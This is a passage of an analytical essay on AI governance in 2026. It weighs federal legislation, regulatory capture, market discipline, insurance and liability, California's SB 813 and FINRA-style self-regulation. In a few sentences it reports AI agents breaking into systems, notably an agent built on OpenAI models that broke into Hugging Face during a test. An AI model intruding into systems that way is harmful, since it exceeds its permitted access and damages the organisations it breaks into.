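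| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat) | Would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Senate draft | Would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal, Democrat) | High-risk systems would need approval before release | A framework that Jayapal has not introduced as a bill |

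Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the Sanders-Casar ban. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers the Senate draft. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports and independent audits. Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The two versions also differ on how far federal rules should override state ones. On 19 November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released another bipartisan outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

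The November elections made such laws more likely but did not guarantee them. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so it would require many Republicans. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

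These laws have little record of punishment so far. The Business Times article stated in November that recent break-ins by AI agents had brought no consequences, although Australia had opened an investigation. The Commission had held its powers for only three months at that point. The June order against Anthropic was not a sanction under an AI safety law.

### Whether regulators can know enough

Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, an objection Amodei himself associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks this justified asking only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, when the risks were still vague. He argues that the risks have become definite enough for binding rules since Mythos. His argument is strongest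 for hacking, where Mythos supplied evidence. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come after them.

The American government is short of people to make these judgements. Chris Fall, director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July after about three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A House draft in June would have given CAISI $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*), or $100 million a year. That is a tenth of what a single developer at Anthropic's $1 billion threshold spends on research.

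Hiring outside evaluators only partly solves this. Anthropic concedes that a mature network of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a rival OpenAI plan, under which the evaluator could not block a release. Most of what the plan needs, including definitions of dangerous capability and institutions to assess it, has yet to be built, and policymakers would have to do much of that work.

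Legislators can also misjudge the danger they are responding to. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill carries fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

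Legislation is also slow. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft in June, then split it into 11 bills to suit House committees. By mid-September none had reached a floor vote, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Supporters reply that a statute can make developers supply the knowledge regulators lack. A developer that wants to sell a model can pay for tests and hand over the results, as drug companies do, and an agency can update technical thresholds without waiting for Congress. Anthropic proposes reviewing these thresholds at least once a year. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether non-expert institutions are suited to governing such an unusual technology and proposes giving ordinary people part of the decision. They could report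 effects that a regulator's engineers might miss, but could not determine whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

Staff shortages do more damage to prior approval than to duties enforced afterwards. A licensing office with too few staff must either delay every model or approve some without examining them properly, while an enforcement office in the same position can concentrate on the most serious cases, though it will miss others.

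### Whether the industry would capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry's few members each have enough at stake to pay for influence, while each member of the public loses so little that they may never notice. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

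A captured AI regulator might write strict rules that keep small rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking this. The duties in Anthropic's framework apply only to developers with large revenue or research budgets, which counts against the accusation. A new entrant would face none of these duties until it had grown, although the prospect of them might discourage its investors.

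Capture could also produce weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in 2024, before most of the present laws existed. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. These were opinions, not measurements of influence, but later events fit them. CSIS, an American think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic wrote that much of the document it published to comply with California's law reflected practices it had followed for years. Writing such practices into law still means that companies face a penalty if they abandon them.

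Industry support for a law does not prove capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that critics should establish what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the move. Anthropic's support for stricter rules does not meet that standard on its own.

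The Commerce Department's dealings with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, raise a more serious suspicion of capture. After months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. The New York Times also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating one of Nvidia's major customers for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Lau and colleagues add that House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. None of this yet proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the same department.

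Carpenter and Moss argue that regulation is not futile, because capture varies in degree and institutions can limit it. In chapters of their book, Daniel Schwarcz examines American states that fund advocates to represent consumers before insurance regulators, and Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of complex industries depend on those industries for information. If McCarty is right, hiring more experts at CAISI would also protect it from capture. Legislators can also limit the damage from capture in advance. Anthropic's framework would require equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities, and compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits, so injured people could still sue if the agency became too friendly to developers.

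### Developers in other countries

A national regulator has less power over a company based abroad, so the EU regulates access to its market. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the provider is based, and generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A foreign developer that wants European customers therefore has a reason to comply.

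This does not work on a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download and has no European business to lose. The Harvard Law Review chapter notes that someone can run a finished model on an ordinary laptop and cites research in which removing a model's safeguards cost about $200. The state can still regulate the companies that host such a model or sell services based on it, but it cannot recall every copy.

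Strict rules might also slow domestic developers while foreign ones carry on. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Casar replies that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei's objection is weaker against testing rules than against a ban, because a developer several months ahead can spend a few weeks on tests and still keep its lead. The objection grows stronger as the lead shrinks. The Business Times article urges Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to seek cooperation on the biggest risks, which could reduce the disadvantage that strict rules create for domestic developers.

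## The case for market discipline

Supporters of market discipline distrust regulators as well as companies, because a regulator's power is concentrated enough for an industry to capture it or an administration to turn it against a company it dislikes. Customers, investors, insurers and courts can each punish a developer without the others' agreement, and it would be very hard to bribe or take over all of them at once. Customers also don't need an official to make them stop buying a bad product, which offers one way out of the regress in which every guardian needs another to watch it.

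In 2023 an American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked the public how to make AI accountable. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart, then researchers at the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah, replied in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that the agency had overlooked the main answer. They argued that markets had held software companies to account for decades. A company that disappoints its customers loses them to rivals, and its bad reputation drives away people who never tried the product. Investors then see its profits fall. Chilson and Rinehart call this system "polycentric", meaning that it has many centres of power, and they count general laws as part of its foundation.

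Advocates of market discipline accept that AI markets can fail because buyers may know much less than the seller about a product's risks, or because a sale can harm people who took no part in it. But they want officials to show that such a failure exists, that a proposed rule would correct it, and that the benefit would exceed the cost. Compliance costs can keep small rivals out, which leaves large companies with less to fear from unhappy customers. Entrepreneurs may correct a failure themselves, for instance by selling safety certificates to developers who want to reassure buyers.

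Some of their evidence counts against their case. They cite an experiment by Adam Chilton and Omri Ben-Shahar to show that compulsory disclosure often achieves little. In it, simpler privacy notices did not significantly change what people understood or were willing to share. If customers ignore plain warnings about privacy, they may also ignore warnings about a developer's safety record, whether the law requires those warnings or a competitor publishes them.

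### Customers who leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation, which he called exit, and complaining from within, which he called voice. Market discipline relies mostly on exit, which is easy for users of AI chatbots. The 170 active users in a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.8 chat assistants each on average, so most of them already had an alternative.

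A dispute over military AI tested market discipline in late February 2026. Anthropic had sought legal guarantees that the government would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

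*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of the app rose 295 per cent in a day. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) uses the same firm's data to show that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, overtook ChatGPT in daily downloads from 1 to 5 March.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday of the surge, but a few days later they were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, a count that included people who had merely pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its more than 900 million weekly users. By June uninstalls had fallen back towards their average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI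 honeymoon?*, and the ChatGPT app had passed a billion monthly users.

Still, OpenAI responded within days. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was working with the Pentagon to clarify its terms (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). He wanted the agreement to state that OpenAI's models should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. By Bovens's test, users had imposed a consequence and received an explanation, but they had no right to question Altman or see the contract. Press criticism may have influenced him as much as the loss of users did.

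Claude also kept some of its gains. Its share of the American market rose from 4.4 per cent to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May. The boycott probably explains only part of this, because Claude was also attracting professional users.

Users could punish OpenAI for this deal because they had read about it in the news. They would probably never hear about a skipped safety test, so they would find it much harder to punish a developer for one. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. If ChatGPT's most critical users have moved to Claude, OpenAI may face fewer complaints about its next military contract.

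The Pentagon also took its business elsewhere. When Anthropic tried to limit how the government used its models, the government found another supplier the same day. The competition that protects customers from a developer that abuses its position also helps a powerful customer get around a developer that refuses on principle.

### Investors who sell or vote

Shareholders have both of Hirschman's options. They can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, or vote to replace the directors. Voting works only if the company's rules give shareholders enough votes.

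Under the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing, public investors would have little say. They would buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these shares together have 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with the other 50.1 per cent. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so if a simple majority decides, four founders could outvote all other shareholders combined. An independent trust chooses most of the board.

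The founders' voting rights do not depend on their economic stake, according to the prospectus, as reported by CNBC and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. They would therefore keep their majority even if they owned much less of the company and had less to lose from a fall in its value. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

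Other technology founders have kept control in similar ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sees their influence in Anthropic's plan. Zuckerberg runs Meta and Musk controls xAI, so founders dominate at least three of the leading American developers.

Investors who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares. Selling would not hurt Anthropic much at first. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Unless its revenue grows fast enough to cover that, it will have to raise more money from investors, and a low share price would make that harder.

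Investors might not use more power to make AI safer. Anthropic warns them that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and shareholders with a majority could stop that. But a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose on most of them if an AI system caused a catastrophe, so it might vote for precautions that an investor in Anthropic alone would reject. Founder control protects the company from both kinds of pressure.

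### Insurers and injured people

An insurer can reward caution before anything goes wrong. Suppose it charges a developer $100 million a year for cover, or $60 million if outside experts test its models. Tests that cost $30 million then pay for themselves. The insurer can also exclude the riskiest uses or refuse to cover the developer, which would alert customers and investors to the danger.

To set these prices, however, the insurer needs to know how likely an accident is and who would be liable for it. AI developers have no long record of large accidents from which to estimate the odds, and the law on liability is unsettled. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only a government can provide.

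Tort law already lets people sue a company that has injured them by failing to take reasonable care, and Hadfield and Freedman note that plaintiffs are suing AI developers over chatbots' alleged role in self-harm. Because the injured person need not be a customer, liability is the main answer that supporters of market discipline can give to the objection that a sale may harm outsiders. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and no agency would need to list those precautions.

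This breaks down when the harm is larger than the company. As an invented example, take a firm worth $1 trillion whose new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $30 billion would halve the risk. The firm can lose at most everything it has, so it counts only the first trillion of the damage:

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion | 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion |
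| Expected loss with the precaution | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Saving | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $20 billion | Loss of $25 billion |

A firm that cares only about money would decline the precaution, even if the courts worked perfectly and made it pay all it could. It would take the precaution only if it stood to lose at least $6 trillion, because half a per cent of that is $30 billion.

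Compulsory insurance could in theory supply the missing $5 trillion. A fair premium for that much cover would be $50 billion without the precaution and $25 billion with it. The $25 billion saving, plus the $5 billion the firm saves on its own account, would just cover the cost of the precaution. But no private insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim. An insurer with $200 billion would go bankrupt long before paying it in full, so it has the same reason as the firm to ignore most of the damage. If the government promised to pay the rest, taxpayers would carry the risk, and officials would have to set the premium for it.

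Compulsory insurance makes more sense for a small developer. A company worth $100 million that could cause $5 billion of damage has little reason to worry about most of that damage. A group of large insurers could pay such a claim, and would have a strong interest in inspecting the company before insuring it.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has instead proposed letting courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, and the company would pay them before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

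Suppose that the weakness in the firm's model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident, that the precaution halves this chance too, and that only one of the two events can happen. The precaution then makes punitive damages 5 percentage points less likely. To close the $25 billion gap in the table, the damages would have to be at least $500 billion, because 5 per cent of $500 billion is $25 billion. The firm could pay that, and would now be better off taking the precaution.

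But if the accident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 5,000 times the harm. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The court hearing the case would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, using evidence that experts dispute. The awards could be smaller if warning accidents were more likely. If the small accident had a 50 per cent chance, $100 billion would be enough. The scheme would not cover a catastrophe that came without warning. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses, so Weil's proposal works best alongside laws that make them report incidents.

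### A market in regulators

Hadfield has also proposed using competition to improve regulation itself. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from the problem that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to no electorate. Her co-author is Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their scheme divides the work:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
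2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them, but may choose which and may switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. It might, for instance, analyse data from a carmaker's vehicles to find dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash.
5. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

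The private regulators compete to be cheaper and less burdensome, which gives them a reason to invest in better inspection methods. Competition should not make them lenient, because a lenient regulator would miss the government's target and lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark concede that this last part may fail. A private regulator wants to please its clients and may help them cheat, so the scheme depends on a government willing and able to catch it. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as cases where oversight was too weak.

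Frontier AI is a difficult case for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark expect a government to find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. They accept that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain with only two or three clients to share. The results would also be hard to measure. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to compare the safety records of different regulators' clients. But if the danger is a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance each year, a regulator that halves the risk and a useless one would probably both have clean records for decades. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge it was meant to be able to do without under the scheme.

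California nearly tried a version of this. An early version of a state bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from unsafe ones. If someone sued over an injury, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. Legislators removed both features (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

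| | Hadfield and Clark's scheme | Early SB 813 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the state approve? | Private regulators that achieve a required result | Private bodies with an acceptable plan for reducing risk | Auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Must developers use them? | Yes | No | No |
| What can the private body do? | Set requirements and impose fines | Grant and withdraw certificates | Assess and report |
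| What is the effect in court? | Not part of the core scheme | Presumption of reasonable care | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps state-approved private experts under the name "independent verification organizations". The state can suspend or end their approval for conflicts of interest or poor work. But the law sets no level of safety that developers must reach and explicitly makes hiring a verifier optional, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to buy an audit.

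The presumption of reasonable care was a weaker substitute for compulsion. It would have attracted developers who feared lawsuits, but also made it harder for injured people to win them. Hadfield and Freedman favour such a presumption and point to a bill in Ohio that contains one. Freedman has an interest in the outcome because he runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under the law as signed, a judge or jury may treat an audit as a sign of care, but nobody yet knows how much weight they will give it.

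California may still move closer to the original scheme. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027, months before the statute's deadline, and to consult experts on placing verifiers inside frontier developers, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Making such checks compulsory would require another law.

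### Few suppliers and fast rivals

Customers can discipline a developer only if they can switch to a competitor. Chilson and Rinehart saw no evidence of concentrated market power in AI in 2023. By early 2026, three apps, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese app DeepSeek, accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent on AI assistants, Huang reports. Yet ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half in March and stood at 46.4 per cent in May, against 27.7 per cent for Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Claude. The market is concentrated, but companies still compete hard in it. Part of Google's gain, however, came from building Gemini into Android phones, which is unrelated to trustworthiness.

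Switching supplier is harder for businesses that build their own products on a model. They may have to rewrite and retest software first, whereas a chatbot user only has to open another app. Competition also does little for customers when every supplier restricts access at once. A small bank that Anthropic had left off its access list for Mythos could not simply turn to OpenAI in June, because OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 too.

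Competition can also reward speed over caution. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself, and that it will not slow development unilaterally. A month later Anthropic delayed a major training run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so competition does not rule out every sacrifice. Its founders were perhaps freer to make that choice because outside shareholders could not outvote them. A developer in a weaker position, or one whose investors had more power, might not have been able to do the same.

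Supporters of market discipline can reply that customers value safety too. A company that handles medical records will not keep buying a model that leaks them, so competition pushes developers to prevent the failures their customers notice. Catastrophic risk is different because it falls on everyone. A customer who pays the full extra cost of a safer model receives only a tiny share of the benefit, and would receive that share anyway if other customers paid instead.

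## The case for industry self-regulation

An AI catastrophe would hurt developers as well as the public. Customers and legislators would probably turn against the whole industry, including careful companies, so each developer has a reason to want its rivals to be careful too. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up their own inspectorate within the year. Supporters of self-regulation want AI developers to set up a similar body before an accident happens.

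They also argue that developers know the systems best. The engineers who train a model see how it behaves months before anyone outside the company, and they know which tests are easy to pass. Companies can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic has substantially rewritten its main safety policy twice since 2023, while none of the House's 11 AI bills had reached a floor vote by mid-September. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, thinks such points make a serious case for giving private experts regulatory authority, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He adds that other countries might accept an independent body's tests more readily than the American government's.

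An invented example shows the extent of the shared interest. Suppose five developers all skip a safety procedure that costs $5 billion a year. Each omission adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $200 billion.

| | Saving for each developer that adopts it | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer adopts the procedure alone | 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion | $5 billion | Loss of $3 billion |
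| All five adopt it | 5% × $200 billion = $10 billion | $5 billion | Gain of $5 billion |

All five developers should therefore sign an agreement to adopt the procedure. But once the other four comply, a developer that cheats saves $5 billion and loses only $2 billion, so the agreement needs a penalty with an expected cost above $3 billion. Without one, developers would still have a shared interest in founding a self-regulatory body, but each would gain by breaking its rules. Developers also count only their own losses, so they would reject a procedure that cost each of them $12 billion, even if the disaster would do the public far more harm than that.

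### Trustees and a foundation

Some developers have built oversight bodies into their own corporate structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a set number of the company's directors and remove those they elected. That number grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised, from one seat in five to a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, became a trustee in October 2026, CNA reported. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

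The trustees thus choose most of the people who can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, but cannot block a release. It is also unclear who reviews the trustees. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. If that rule still applies after the planned stock market listing, the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes would give them much of the majority they need.

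A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. After the company's reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares but could appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

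The committee formally has more power over a release than Anthropic's trustees do. But when the structure took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was held mostly by those same directors.

In November 2023, an earlier board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. No one disputed their legal right to dismiss him, but using it might have left them in charge of a company without most of its staff.

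### What a safety policy binds

Frontier developers also publish policies that tie precautions to capabilities. For example, a developer may promise to strengthen its security and safeguards before releasing a model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

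In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It replaced the old structure with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

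This is a respectable argument, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause is supposed to withstand competition, and one that lapses when competitors are close restrains a developer only when it has little to lose by pausing. Neither the board nor the trust prevented the change, although Anthropic's rules required the board to approve revisions to the policy after consulting the trust. The directors and trustees may have found the argument convincing, but the public had no part in the decision and could not have reversed it.

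OpenAI's earlier policy, from April 2025, has a similar exception that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because both companies have such exceptions, each one's caution depends partly on the other's.

California's SB 53 now gives AI developers' safety frameworks some legal force, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a fine for breaking its framework by weakening the framework first.

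Anthropic delayed a major training run by six weeks in November even though it had dropped the pledge. A company can show restraint without a promise, but outsiders cannot count on it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It recounts that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and set a very high bar for blocking a dangerous model. The draft favoured the industry more than the company's public proposals did. After it leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

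### How FINRA works

Many supporters of self-regulation prefer an industry-wide body because a single company can always change its own policy. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members, and can fine them or expel them from the market. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board.

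FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that supervises it under a law Congress passed in 1938. The relationship works in four steps:

1. FINRA proposes a rule, and the SEC approves or rejects it after public comment.
2. FINRA examines firms and brings cases against those it suspects of breaking its rules or federal securities law.
3. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.
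4. If FINRA neglects its duties, the SEC can change its rules, limit its activities or withdraw its registration.

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the government to keep a shotgun behind the door, loaded but seldom used. The SEC became more involved than that. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, authority has gradually shifted to the agency, which increasingly determines FINRA's rules and reviews its decisions. Cato considers some of this justified because a private body that can shut a firm out of its trade has a power much like a government's.

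Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, as well as standards the industry developed. Frontier AI has no comparable body of federal law for a self-regulator to enforce. FINRA's record is also disputed, even though the SEC oversees it.

### From a watchdog to a private club

The AI version began as a plan for supervised self-regulation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Mark Thomas proposed such a plan in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. An article in Lawfare argued for this approach because AI risk is a collective action problem, like the one in the example above, and financial regulators have spent nearly a century refining an institution for such problems.

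The idea gained prominence on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is probably only a few years away, and he wanted a standards body operating before the end of the year. According to TechCentral, frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would pay most of the costs.

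Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

The administration was working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) said the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. That is doubtful, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for the futures industry. The SEC has long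 supervised a self-regulator but has no particular knowledge of AI, so it would have struggled to notice if the new body's tests were too easy.

The plan for a public-private body then stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order, but it lost momentum after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to 李's account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together.

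*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body with no government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December, and the companies had not said how the authority would enforce its standards. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does.

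| | Who supervises it? | Must companies take part? | What happens to a company that fails? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The SEC | Yes, to sell securities to the public | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Operating since 2007 |
| Hassabis's plan | The US government | Not at first, later yes | Eventually, no US deployment of the model | Proposal |
| Treasury-backed plan | The SEC | Undecided | Undecided | No body created |
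| Standards Authority | No public body | Undecided | Not stated | No confirmed launch |

Over ten weeks, the plan lost the feature that gives FINRA its power. The authority might still be useful, since common rules for reporting incidents would let developers learn from one another's mistakes. In Bovens's terms, though, it would be a forum that could question developers and judge their conduct, but they would not yet face consequences.

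### The White House Accord and other pledges

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to People Matters, the companies promised internal controls on their models, dedicated oversight teams, external audits and board supervision. The pact is voluntary, but it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a regulator.

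The signatories met officials on 3 December and set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

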